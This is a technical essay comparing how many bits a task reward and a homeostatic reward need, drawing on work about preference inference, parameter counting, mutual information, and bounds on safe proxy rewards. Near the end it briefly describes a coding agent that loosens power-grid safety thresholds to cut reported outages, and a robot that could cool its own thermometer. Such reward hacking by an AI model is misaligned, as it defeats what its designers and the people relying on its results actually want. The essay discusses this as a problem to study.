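So far the designer has known the reward and only had to measure it. Someone who sees only the robot's behaviour would have to infer the reward, and might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether this works for human behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

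Many pairs fit, and some of them are absurd. For the task robot, the sensible explanation is a planner that looks for the best route and a reward for reaching the dock and avoiding heat. Here are three others that fit just as well:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner follows π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for whatever move π makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the move with the highest immediate reward.
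- The reward is −1 for whatever move π makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the move with the lowest immediate reward.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that pairs like these are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair needs only a description of π and a few extra instructions, so it can't be much more complex than π. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that if (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the person's wants are reversed and they plan to get the opposite of what they want. Reversing both parts takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs have similar complexity.

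These proofs assume a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a reward have short programs. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that a language could instead encode the correct pair as the single character "0" and make every other pair extremely long, and that the constant between two languages can be arbitrarily large. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that human biases are intricate, people disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple method for separating biases from preferences. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which behaviour alone can't supply.

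A published reply accepts the proofs but objects to the conjecture. Human biases may be intricate, but human behaviour is too, so the sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. In that case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer, because each one contains π, and the shortest program for π would generate it from the sensible pair. The reply adds that a similar argument would count against physics, where one could "explain" all of history with an empty initial state and a law that lists every event. Armstrong answered that the sensible pair also determines how far each human decision falls short of the best one. A program for the behaviour alone need not contain this information, so he expects the pair to be longer.

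The reply's objection is a good one, because showing that something is complex doesn't show that a simpler alternative exists. Armstrong's answer gives a reason to expect one but doesn't prove it exists. For the toy robots, the reply's hypothesis is even likely, since a short reward did produce the behaviour. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. In the formula language, two minus signs add 10 bits, so a strict preference for short descriptions would favour the ordinary pair. But control engineers often write objectives to be minimised, and in a language built around that convention, the robot's reward would need the extra signs instead.

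The result also affects how to measure the description length of the robots' rewards. If the designer could choose the planner freely, the reward could be zero everywhere, and a planner that drives to the dock could contain the whole specification. The reward would be very short, but the total description would be no shorter. The comparison avoids this by training both robots with the same algorithm, so neither designer can move bits from the reward into the planner.

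### Charging for the reward function

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to rule out explanations that merely restate the behaviour. The proposal asks whether a policy is goal-directed, and it counts a goal as an explanation only if the goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ about the environment and a utility function U (a discounted sum of rewards) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

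C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

C measures complexity, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) penalizes beliefs that depart from a default ζ₀ in which simple environments are more likely. The penalty prevents someone from encoding the policy in the beliefs, for example by supposing that the agent expects a disaster if it ever deviates from that policy.

Writing a reward that gives 1 for whatever π does requires a full description of π, so C(U) is about as large as C(π). Since π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π, g can't be much above zero, and the reward explains nothing. For the task robot, a table with one of four moves for each of the 256 cells takes 512 bits, compared with 173 for the whole task reward in the formula language. For the homeostatic robot, whose moves also depend on charge and temperature, a table for all 2.56 million states would take about 5.1 million bits. The proposal also excludes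 the reversed pair because it assumes that the agent tries to get more utility, which in Mindermann and Armstrong's terms adds an assumption about the planner.

Kosoy's first version of C counts computing time and memory as well as description length. If an ordinary program can simulate the agent's beliefs, description length alone would leave almost no gap to measure, because "the best policy for U given ζ" fully describes the policy and is only slightly longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. The added terms use logarithms, so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. A goal-directed policy is then one that takes either a lot of storage or a lot of computation to match. Kosoy later gave a version without these terms, in which the default beliefs cover all computable environments and no program can compute them exactly.

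This penalty separates a reward of 173 bits from a table of 5 million, but it can't be used to determine whether 173 bits is really more than 148, because the measure, like Kolmogorov complexity, is fixed only up to a constant that depends on the language. The version that also penalizes computation requires someone to choose how heavily to weight it.

### Estimating description length with real systems

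A study from 2026 shows how researchers can estimate description length for much larger systems. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, wanted to test the idea that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and that later post-training only brings this knowledge out. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

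C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

In the conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), the program can use a model's weights θ, which don't count toward its length. The robots' target test fits this definition, with random starts as the inputs and δ = 95%. The learning algorithm, the floor and the robot's body would replace θ.

The study tests SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion, on three tasks: school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and instructions with checkable rules, such as not using commas. Because the shortest program is uncomputable, Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt with a few examples, others training data and code to fine-tune the model on it, and others ready-made adjustments to the model's weights. They used the model itself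 to compress the prompts and training data, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store.

The pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the mathematics problems without help, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model to 72.2%. On translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to reference translations. On instruction following, the models reached their best scores with much longer programs, of slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

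Routine code makes up much of the shortest programs. The Python script for the prompting methods takes 3,704 bits before it includes any prompt, so small differences between short programs may reflect the script more than the task. The toy robots have the same problem, since their descriptions contain only 48 bits of numbers and a few hundred bits of formula.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best score on instructions. SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, for mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores only slightly further. Scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's best mathematics score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%.

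This large fall in conditional complexity doesn't mean that the information became unnecessary. SmolLM3's developers used about 150 gigabytes of post-training data, which the count excludes because it takes the finished model as given. The data also included material for the same mathematics and instruction tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could partly explain the drop. They could not measure how much information about a task a model contains, which they define as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). The first term would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without a pre-trained model.

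The choice of language matters here too. The study treats Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so their code doesn't count towards the description length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by putting a whole solution into a library, but say they did not. The most specialised library they used compresses text with a language model. A library containing the drive formula would shorten the homeostatic robot's description, as the built-in command did, so a robot comparison would need a similar list of the code that isn't counted.

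The measured lengths are upper bounds, and some may be very loose. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is roughly the space needed to store 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that stored the training data and repeated the training might reach similar weights with far fewer bits, since the study reports about 30 million bits for its largest dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to find shorter programs by combining stored data with a few stored parameters, but failed. They could not tell whether their existing programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

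A designer could use the same procedure on the robots by writing many rewards of each kind in one fixed language, training a robot on each, and plotting the reward's length against the robot's success rate on the target test. The plot would show the shortest reward of each kind found so far. If those were the 173-bit task reward and the 148-bit penalty, the homeostatic reward would be 25 bits shorter, but finding a shorter way to describe a rectangle could change that result.

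## Counting by free parameters

A designer can also ignore the code and count only the free parameters, which are the numbers in the specification that the designer could have set differently. This count requires no agreement on a programming language, and the numbers usually appear in a table. Papers that compare rewards tend to use this count or a rougher one, the number of terms. A term is one component of the reward, such as a penalty for leaning, and each term has a weight.

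Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used a deliberately short reward to train humanoid robots to walk. They write that rewards for such tasks often have 20 or more terms while theirs has fewer than 10, and that fewer terms make tuning easier. But a term can contain more than one number. Their penalty for straying from a default pose needs a default angle for each joint, and the schedule that raises all the penalty weights during training has its own settings. They also encouraged a symmetrical walk through symmetry augmentation, which works on the training data instead of the reward, so a count of reward terms doesn't include it.

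### What the homeostatic count leaves out

Keramati and Gutkin write that their drive function has "two degrees of freedom", the exponents m and n. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, which applies the same model to eating, also names only m and n as free parameters. Two is the right count for the shape of the formula, but running the model requires other numbers too.

The designer also has to choose N, the number of internal variables, and a setpoint for each. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, gave a simulated agent two resources to regulate, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and two kinds of bodily fatigue, one that depends on how far it has moved without resting and one that builds up when it goes too long without sleep. A drive with N variables has N + 2 parameters, or 2N + 2 if each variable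 also has a weight. The toy robot has two weighted variables and therefore six parameters.

The estimated effect of each outcome, which an animal gets from taste and smell, is easier to overlook. Ten foods and three nutrients would require thirty estimates. An animal might learn or inherit them, but Keramati and Gutkin set them by hand when they simulated an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. One group drank the water, and the other received it through a tube into the stomach. They set the estimated effect equal to the true effect for the first group and to zero for the second. Only the first group of simulated animals learned to peck the key, although the exponents were the same for both. So whether the behaviour appeared depended on a number outside the "two degrees of freedom".

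The toy robot doesn't need these estimates because its reward uses readings from its battery gauge and thermometer before and after each step. The count of six therefore covers every number in the reward, but not those that describe the robot's body, such as how fast it heats up.

The task robot also has six parameters if the dock's cell and the two corners of the hot zone count as one number each. If the designer writes each cell as a column and a row, the robot has nine. Both versions take 48 bits and describe the same reward, so the parameter count depends on notation.

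### Written and effective parameters

Some written parameters are redundant. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number does not change which policies are best, so the task robot's three amounts, +10, −5 and −0.1, matter only relative to one another. The designer can fix the step penalty at 1 and write the other two amounts as 100 and 50. This removes one 8-bit number and reduces the task reward from 48 bits to 40.

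The homeostatic robot has the same redundancy in its weights. Doubling both w_c and w_T doubles the sum inside the drive formula, which multiplies every drive, and so every reward, by 2^(1/m). Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the designer can set w_c to 1, which leaves five numbers and again 40 bits.

The numbers that remain are the effective parameters. Each robot has six written parameters and five effective ones. This count assumes that the overall size of the reward doesn't affect the learning algorithm. If it does, the scale can affect whether a trained robot passes the target test, and the extra 8 bits have to be added back for both robots.

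Redundancy can also depend on the situation. With a single internal variable and no weight, the drive is

D = ( |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m) = |h* − h|^(n/m)

so n = 4, m = 2 gives exactly the same drive as n = 6, m = 3. The two degrees of freedom are then really one. They become separate when there is a second variable, because the root applies to the sum of both deviations.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare models of data. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010) uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model by about two points for each written parameter, plus a correction for small samples. The preferred model had a penalty of about 4,000 but still scored better than a simpler one because it fitted the data much better. The paper also considers an "effective" number of parameters, which is smaller when many parameters can change with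 little effect on the fit.

Parameters also differ in how finely the designer has to set them. Eight bits for an exponent allows 256 values, but a designer may only ever consider 1, 2, 3 and 4, which requires 2 bits. With two setpoints and one weight ratio at 8 bits each and two exponents at 2 bits each, the homeostatic reward takes 28 bits. That is 12 fewer than if every parameter took 8 bits, but the number of effective parameters is five in both cases.

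### One number can hold a whole table

The bare count fails more seriously if a parameter can have unlimited precision. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that one formula with a single parameter α can reproduce any finite dataset, to any chosen accuracy:

f(x) = sin²( 2^(xτ) · arcsin √α )

Here x is the position of a value in the list and τ is the number of bits of accuracy for each value. Boué changed α to produce drawings of animals, small images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

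A simpler version of the trick, which Boué builds first, works on the toy robots. Number the four moves 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left, and suppose that the right moves in four cells are left, up, down, right, or 3, 0, 2, 1. In binary these are 11, 00, 10 and 01. Written one after another behind a binary point, they make 0.11001001, which is 0.78515625 in decimal. To read the moves back, multiply by 4, take the whole-number part as the first move and repeat with what is left:

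- 0.78515625 × 4 = 3.140625, so the first move is 3.
- 0.140625 × 4 = 0.5625, so the second is 0.
- 0.5625 × 4 = 2.25, so the third is 2.
- 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the fourth is 1.

The 512-bit table of moves for all 256 cells could be written as a single number with about 155 decimal digits. A reward for following that table would have that number as its only free parameter, fewer than either toy robot has, and would contain the entire policy.

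Even a formula that wasn't designed for storage can encode arbitrary data in one parameter. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the family of curves sin(αx), whose only parameter is α. This family has infinite VC dimension, which means that for any number of suitably placed points, some α makes the curve positive at exactly the ones a designer picks. The paper concludes that choosing parameters is itself choosing an encoding, and that there is no reason to treat any one encoding as the right one.

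### Charging for precision

The trick works only if α is exact. Rounding 0.78515625 to 0.785 changes the fourth move from right to up. The four moves stay correct as long as α is at least 201/256 and less than 202/256, an interval of width 1/256. This suggests a fairer charge for any parameter:

cost in bits = log₂( range / tolerable error )

The range is the span of values the designer might have used, and the tolerable error is the width of the interval that works. For α, the range is 1 and the tolerable error is 1/256, so specifying it takes 8 bits, the same as four moves at 2 bits each. The full table takes 512 bits no matter how few parameters hold it.

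*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* similarly interprets a model's complexity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions it contains, so settings that predict nearly the same data add little complexity. For the robots, two settings are distinguishable if one passes the target test and the other fails. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* gives two practical reasons to avoid a model that is very sensitive to its parameters: good values are hard to find, and values that suit one sample may describe the next one badly. Likewise, a finely balanced drive might pass the test on one set of a hundred starts and fail on another.

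The charge should apply to both robots. The 28-bit count relaxes the exponents but leaves the task robot's amounts at full precision, even though a wide range of amounts would give the same best policy. Without discounting, the docking reward doesn't affect the best policy, because every route that reaches the dock earns it once and a robot that never docks accumulates step penalties forever. The penalty for a hot cell only has to outweigh the longest detour it might cause. On a 16 × 16 floor, going around a rectangle adds at most 30 steps, so any penalty from 31 to 255 times the step penalty keeps the robot out. Since 225 of the 256 possible values work, specifying one takes only about 0.2 bits. Nearly all of the remaining 24 bits specify locations.

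| Bits for the numbers in the reward | Task robot | Homeostatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Every written number at 8 bits | 48 | 48 |
| Overall scale removed | 40 | 40 |
| Exponents limited to 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 40 | 28 |
| Task amounts also charged by tolerance | about 24 | 28 |

The homeostatic designer could reply that setpoints have tolerances too. If the temperature scale runs from 0 to 128 °C and any setpoint within 4 °C of the resting temperature works, specifying T* takes log₂(128/8) = 4 bits instead of 8, and the robots are tied again at 24 bits. To find out whether 4 °C is a realistic tolerance, the designer would have to train robots at many settings and see which ones pass.

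The result also depends on the parameter's range and the scale used to measure it. Doubling the range adds one bit. The penalties from 31 to 255 fill 88% of a linear scale from 0 to 255, but only about 38% of a logarithmic scale from 1 to 256, so specifying a penalty to within that tolerance takes 0.2 bits on the linear scale and 1.4 bits on the logarithmic one. Counting bits of precision stops a designer from hiding a table in one number, but designers still have to agree on ranges and scales before they count.

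### How precise do the exponents have to be?

Keramati and Gutkin provide a little evidence about tolerance. They asked whether an agent with no initial knowledge would learn to avoid dangerous internal states without visiting them. Their simulated agent had one internal variable with a setpoint of 0, which it could raise or lower in steps of one unit. It moved at random at first, so a long run in one direction was unlikely, and whenever it came back, it had already learned that the step away was punishing. An agent that started at 30 never went more than 40 units from the setpoint in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61.

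They describe this result as insensitive to m and n, as well as to the starting state, the exploration rate and the discount factor. These settings changed how fast the agents converged and how often they visited each state, but the agents still stayed within a boundary. If every exponent works, the tolerable error is the whole range, so specifying an exponent takes log₂(1) = 0 bits.

The evidence for the exponents is thin, however. The simulations used n = 4, with one alternative run at m = n = 1. With one internal variable, only the ratio n/m could matter, and the simulations tested just two values of it. Keramati and Gutkin say the result extends to several variables, but these simulations don't show how exponents affect a trade-off between two needs, which is the homeostatic robot's main problem when its battery is low and the shortest route is hot.

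The number of bits needed also depends on what the designer wants the agent to do. Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to reproduce the four findings from animal experiments. If both exponents come from 1, 2, 3 and 4, only three of the sixteen pairs qualify: m = 2 with n = 3 or 4, and m = 3 with n = 4. Specifying that the pair is one of these three takes log₂(16/3), or about 2.4 bits. Specifying each exponent separately takes 2 bits each, or 4 in total, because it identifies one particular pair when any of the three would do. Since parameters can compensate for one another, it is generally safer to base the bit count on the fraction of all combinations that work than on each parameter's tolerance alone.

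### The reward of a walking robot

Real robot rewards contain more numbers than the toy ones. Menlo's *Reward Design*, documentation for a humanoid robot called Asimov, lists 13 terms for walking. Eleven have stated weights, such as +1.0 for following a commanded speed, −5.0 for leaning and −0.0002 for torque. The weights of the other two, for posture and an upright torso, depend on a training schedule. Menlo also gives typical tolerances for six joints and a footfall force limit of about 350 newtons. That makes 18 stated numbers. Removing the overall scale leaves 17, which take 136 bits at 8 bits each. The schedules would add more.

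Eight bits per weight may be too many. Ten of the eleven weights have only one significant figure, and a single digit with one of five powers of ten has 45 possible values, or about 5.5 bits. Even that may be too many. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) gives an example of tuning a legged robot's reward by hand, with coefficients that include 1, 100 and 10,000. Choosing among eight powers of ten would take only 3 bits. But rounded weights show only how finely the engineers searched, and a coarse search can succeed by luck or miss a much better setting. The paper proposes replacing some penalties with constraints, which are limits the robot must stay within, so that engineers can express what they want more directly.

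The robot's hardware limits the choice of some of Menlo's numbers but doesn't fix their values. The tolerances are 0.5 for the knee and for hip pitch, but only 0.2 for ankle pitch and 0.12 for ankle roll, because the real ankle has a limited range. That range rules out an ankle tolerance of 0.5, but it doesn't determine whether the roll tolerance should be 0.12 or 0.15. Similarly, Menlo added stability penalties because Asimov has a narrow stance, and the robot's light legs made it reasonable to reward time in the air.

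A formula can remove the choice altogether. Seo and colleagues compute the limit on each joint's commands from the distance between the joint's default position and its physical limit, which they say reduces the need for tuning. These limits are not part of the reward, but a designer could set pose tolerances in the same way. If every tolerance were a fixed fraction of the joint's range, one number would replace Menlo's six and save 40 bits, provided the ranges were counted as part of the body's specification and not the reward's.

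Some rewards already contain corrections of this kind. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains robots with different bodies, uses a reward of 23 terms and averages the joint penalties over the number of joints, so that adding joints doesn't inflate the penalty. *HORIZON* (2026) divides a penalty on joint power by the robot's mass. These corrections let a designer reuse a weight that might otherwise need retuning for each body. Other weights are still specific to a body part. For example, *HORIZON* penalises deviations with a weight of −0.4 at the hip and −0.04 at the thigh and calf.

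Menlo also reports that getting the robot to walk outside the simulator depended more on accurate models of its motors and on the timing of its sensors than on reward design. Even a full count of the reward's parameters would therefore miss many of the numbers that determined whether the robot walked.

### When training sets the parameters

In all these rewards, a person chose each number or the rule that produced it. A learned reward model instead uses a neural network whose weights are set by training. The designer collects judgments, for example about which of two robot runs is better, and trains the network to score the better run higher.

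If the designer of the homeostatic robot replaced the drive formula with a small network that takes charge and temperature as inputs and has two layers of 64 units, the network would have 4,417 weights in place of the formula's six numbers. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 70,672 bits. The designer would have chosen only the number and size of the layers, a few training settings and perhaps 500 judgments between pairs, each containing at most one bit. Counting parameters makes the learned reward more than 700 times as complex as the written one, although the designer made far fewer than 4,417 choices.

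Many of those weights are also redundant. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. There are 64! ways to order 64 units, so about 296 bits per layer record only an arbitrary order. Most of the remaining weights can probably change a little without affecting which robots pass the test, but nobody can determine those tolerances by inspecting the network. The weights also compensate for one another, so counting bits for each weight separately is misleading.

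## Counting the information the designer passes to the agent

The learned reward's 70,672 bits of weights contain at most 500 bits about what the designer wants, because training can't add information that the designer's 500 judgments lacked. Most of the stored bits reflect random starting values and the details of the training algorithm, and mutual information excludes them.

The mutual information between two unknown quantities X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

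I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X before someone learns Y, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. For N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N bits. Suppose an agent knows only that its designer wants it to stop on one of the floor's 256 cells, all equally likely. A reward that specifies the cell removes all 8 bits of uncertainty, and a reward that specifies only the row removes 4. If the designer specifies a random wrong cell half the time, the reward is still 8 bits long but removes only about 3 bits of uncertainty.

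A long specification can have no mutual information with what the designer wants. If the designer of the task robot sets the 256 potentials in a shaping table by tossing coins, the table takes 2,048 bits at 8 bits per potential, and probably no program much shorter than that could print it. The mutual information is still zero, because the coin tosses don't depend on what the designer wants.

Translating a reward from Python into the 32-symbol language doesn't change its mutual information with the designer's wants, so the choice of language no longer matters. The count depends instead on the choice of prior, which gives the probability of each possible want before the designer writes anything. If everyone knows that the designer uses only the four corner cells, naming one of them conveys 2 bits rather than 8.

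The measure also separates information about the designer from information about the world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider environments with n states and m actions, where all possible transition rules are equally likely. They prove that an optimal policy for any non-constant reward contains exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. For 256 cells and four moves, that is 512 bits, and the designer need not have supplied any of them.

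This distinction affects how to count the bits in the task robot's reward, which uses 24 bits to specify the dock's cell and the hot rectangle. If the designer only wants the robot charged and undamaged, those bits describe the floor rather than the designer's goal. The homeostatic robot can learn the same facts by driving around.

### What a message of k bits can convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses mutual information to work out how much a designer must tell a very capable agent. A true reward r* represents what the designer wants by giving every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* out in full, so the agent receives a message of k bits, such as code or a set of preference judgments, and builds a proxy reward r̂ from it. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest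 expected proxy reward.

The proxy can depend on the designer's wants only through the message, which gives

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

A message of k bits has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so its entropy, and therefore the information it conveys about r*, is at most k bits. Processing the message into a reward can lose information about r* but can't create any. If the designer can vary the message's length, the average length can be slightly below the mutual information, by at most about 23 bits when the mutual information is 2.33 million bits.

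Each toy robot's 48 bits of numbers can therefore convey at most 48 bits about what the designer wants, if the formulas were already settled.

### The bound on a safe reward

The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues gives a minimum for the mutual information that a safe proxy needs:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

- V† is the safety threshold, the average true reward that the agent has to reach. Anything below it counts as catastrophic.
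- V̄ is the average true reward that results when the agent maximises the best reward function anyone could pick without information about the designer or the environment. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.
- p_att measures attainability. For a given outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. p_att is the largest such average for any outcome.
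- d(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is the average evidence, in bits, that one toss of a coin with probability p of heads gives against the claim that the probability is q.

The threshold can't be higher than what an agent achieves with the best policy chosen without information. Marklund and colleagues expect such policies to be fairly harmless. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward could rearrange the world into something nobody wants, so they expect V̄ to be close to zero.

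Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the uninformed baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

Dividing by one in a million gives a bound of about 2.33 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. A designer who only answered yes-or-no questions would have to answer at least that many.

Marklund and colleagues work through a simplified case that shows where the million comes from. One in a hundred outcomes is safe and has reward 1, and the rest are unsafe and have reward 0. (The term σ̄/2 allows for negative rewards, so it isn't needed here.) The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group, so the proxy has to work for all of them.

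The agent picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, this outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the true reward in each group. The groups are independent, so the designer has to supply those bits separately for each of the million groups. In effect, the proxy contains a list of safe outcomes long enough that the agent will probably be able to attain one of them.

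The bound changes much more with attainability than with the share of outcomes that are safe:

| Minimum bits at a threshold of 0.5 | Attainability 1 in 1,000,000 | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | Attainability 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 outcome in 10 is safe | 737,000 | 737 | 15 |
| 1 outcome in 100 is safe | 2.33 million | 2,330 | 47 |
| 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe | 3.98 million | 3,980 | 80 |

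With a baseline of 0.01, a 48-bit message can meet the bound only if attainability is about 0.05 or more. Even then the message may fail, because the theorem gives a minimum and doesn't show that any particular message is enough.

### Independent outcomes and limited agents

The theorem assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The task robot shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each complete run across the floor is an outcome and the robot starts in a random cell. It can produce a given run only if it starts in that run's first cell, so attainability is at most 1/256. With the same threshold and baseline, the bound is about 596 bits, but the task reward takes only 173 bits in the formula language, including its code. If a robot trained on this reward passes the target test, it does so because a rule such as "avoid these cells" applies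 to an enormous number of runs at once.

A second theorem allows for some generalisation of this kind. It assumes a known partition of the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p_att is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a cell. For the toy robots, one cell could contain every run that reaches the dock in time and below 60 °C. Such a run exists from nearly every start, so p_att is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 2.3 bits.

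Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps much in harder cases. Their example is a coding agent for a company, where an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and software logs. They guess, for illustration, that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They then suppose that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, in which case grouping them doesn't change attainability.

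The bound depends heavily on whether outcomes are attainable together or independently. Consider a cell of a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the bound falls to about 3.7 bits. Real outcomes probably lie somewhere in between, and the theorem can't determine where.

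The bound also applies only to an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy without restraint. In a third theorem, Marklund and colleagues penalise the agent for departing from the best policies available without information. They show that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent does better on average than those policies, provided that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proxy in the proof is mostly noise with a weak trace of the true reward, so the improvement may be tiny. Still, the result explains why a limited robot can benefit from a short reward that would be dangerous for a much more capable one.

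### Wants that match the world

Another assumption is that what the designer wants is independent of what an agent could bring about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the current state of the world contains a lot of information about what people want. People have changed the world to suit themselves and continue to do so. They also evolved in it, so they want things it already has, such as oxygen.

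This doesn't directly contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns everything a capable agent could bring about, including a world without oxygen. This matters more for weak agents. A warehouse robot can't remove the oxygen, so every future it can reach has the oxygen its designer wants, and the reward doesn't need to specify it.

The later paper also questions the kind of baseline used in the bound. Marklund and colleagues first defined catastrophe by what a highly competent agent would achieve with an unrelated goal, but came to see this as problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They now use the value of a course of events that is independent of human wants and has the simplest possible distribution. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, a very short program can fill the whole world with air or with random blocks, but neither produces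 the city that a player spent years building. The baseline of 0.01 in the worked case is likewise an assumption about an agent that nobody has observed.

### Rewards read from a body

Finally, the theorem requires that, for given wants, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. Without this condition, a designer who knew the environment wouldn't need a contingency list and could just name an outcome that is both safe and attainable. In the simplified case, one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable, so about one in a hundred million is both. Naming one would take about 27 bits, about 20 for the environment and 7 for the designer's wants, which would fit in a 48-bit message.

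Whether a homeostatic reward meets the condition depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an outcome is only the sequence of cells the robot visits. The robot's drive depends on which cells are hot, so the same setpoints reward different routes on different floors. The induced reward is the reward over external histories that an internal reward produces through a given body. Under this definition of an outcome, the induced reward depends on the environment, so the condition fails.

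Including the battery gauge and thermometer readings in each outcome can make the homeostatic reward a fixed function of the outcome again. The floor then only determines which readings follow from which moves. The theorem applies again, and the homeostatic robot's 48 bits are subject to the same bound as the task robot's.

The designer can still break the condition by measuring the environment before writing the reward. A homeostatic designer does this by setting T* to the robot's resting temperature in a particular warehouse, and a task designer does it by looking up the dock's cell. Such measurements can make a short reward work well in one place, but the reward may fail if someone moves the dock or turns up the heating.

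Readings can also differ from what the designer cares about. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that is rewarded for reducing outages on a power grid. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Similarly, a sufficiently capable homeostatic robot could cool its thermometer while its motors overheat.

### What a body can add

The argument behind k ≥ I(r*; r̂) also shows how much a body could save. Let B be the body, and suppose the proxy depends on both the message and the body. Together they convey at most I(r*; B) bits through the body and k bits through the message, so

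k ≥ I(r*; r̂) − I(r*; B)

If someone chose the body without regard to what the designer wants, so that it matches only by chance, then I(r*; B) is zero. However complicated the body and its behaviour are, the message has to be as long as before. Adding setpoints doesn't shorten the message, because they are part of it.

A robot's body can provide information about the designer's goal when the robot and designer share needs. Suppose the designer wants a room kept at a whole number of degrees from 0 to 31 °C, with all values equally likely, so identifying the target takes 5 bits. If the robot works best at a temperature unrelated to the designer's comfort, its body gives no information about the target. If it always works best within 2 °C of the temperature the designer likes, its body narrows the 32 possibilities to about five, which provides about 2.7 bits. The toy robot's body also helps,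 because its designer wants it charged and undamaged and its internal variables measure charge and heat.

These savings are small next to a bound of 2.33 million bits. To save a substantial fraction of that, a body's drives would have to match an enormous number of its designer's specific wants. The drives of an animal that evolved alongside people might match many of them, but drives based on a battery and a thermometer can't.

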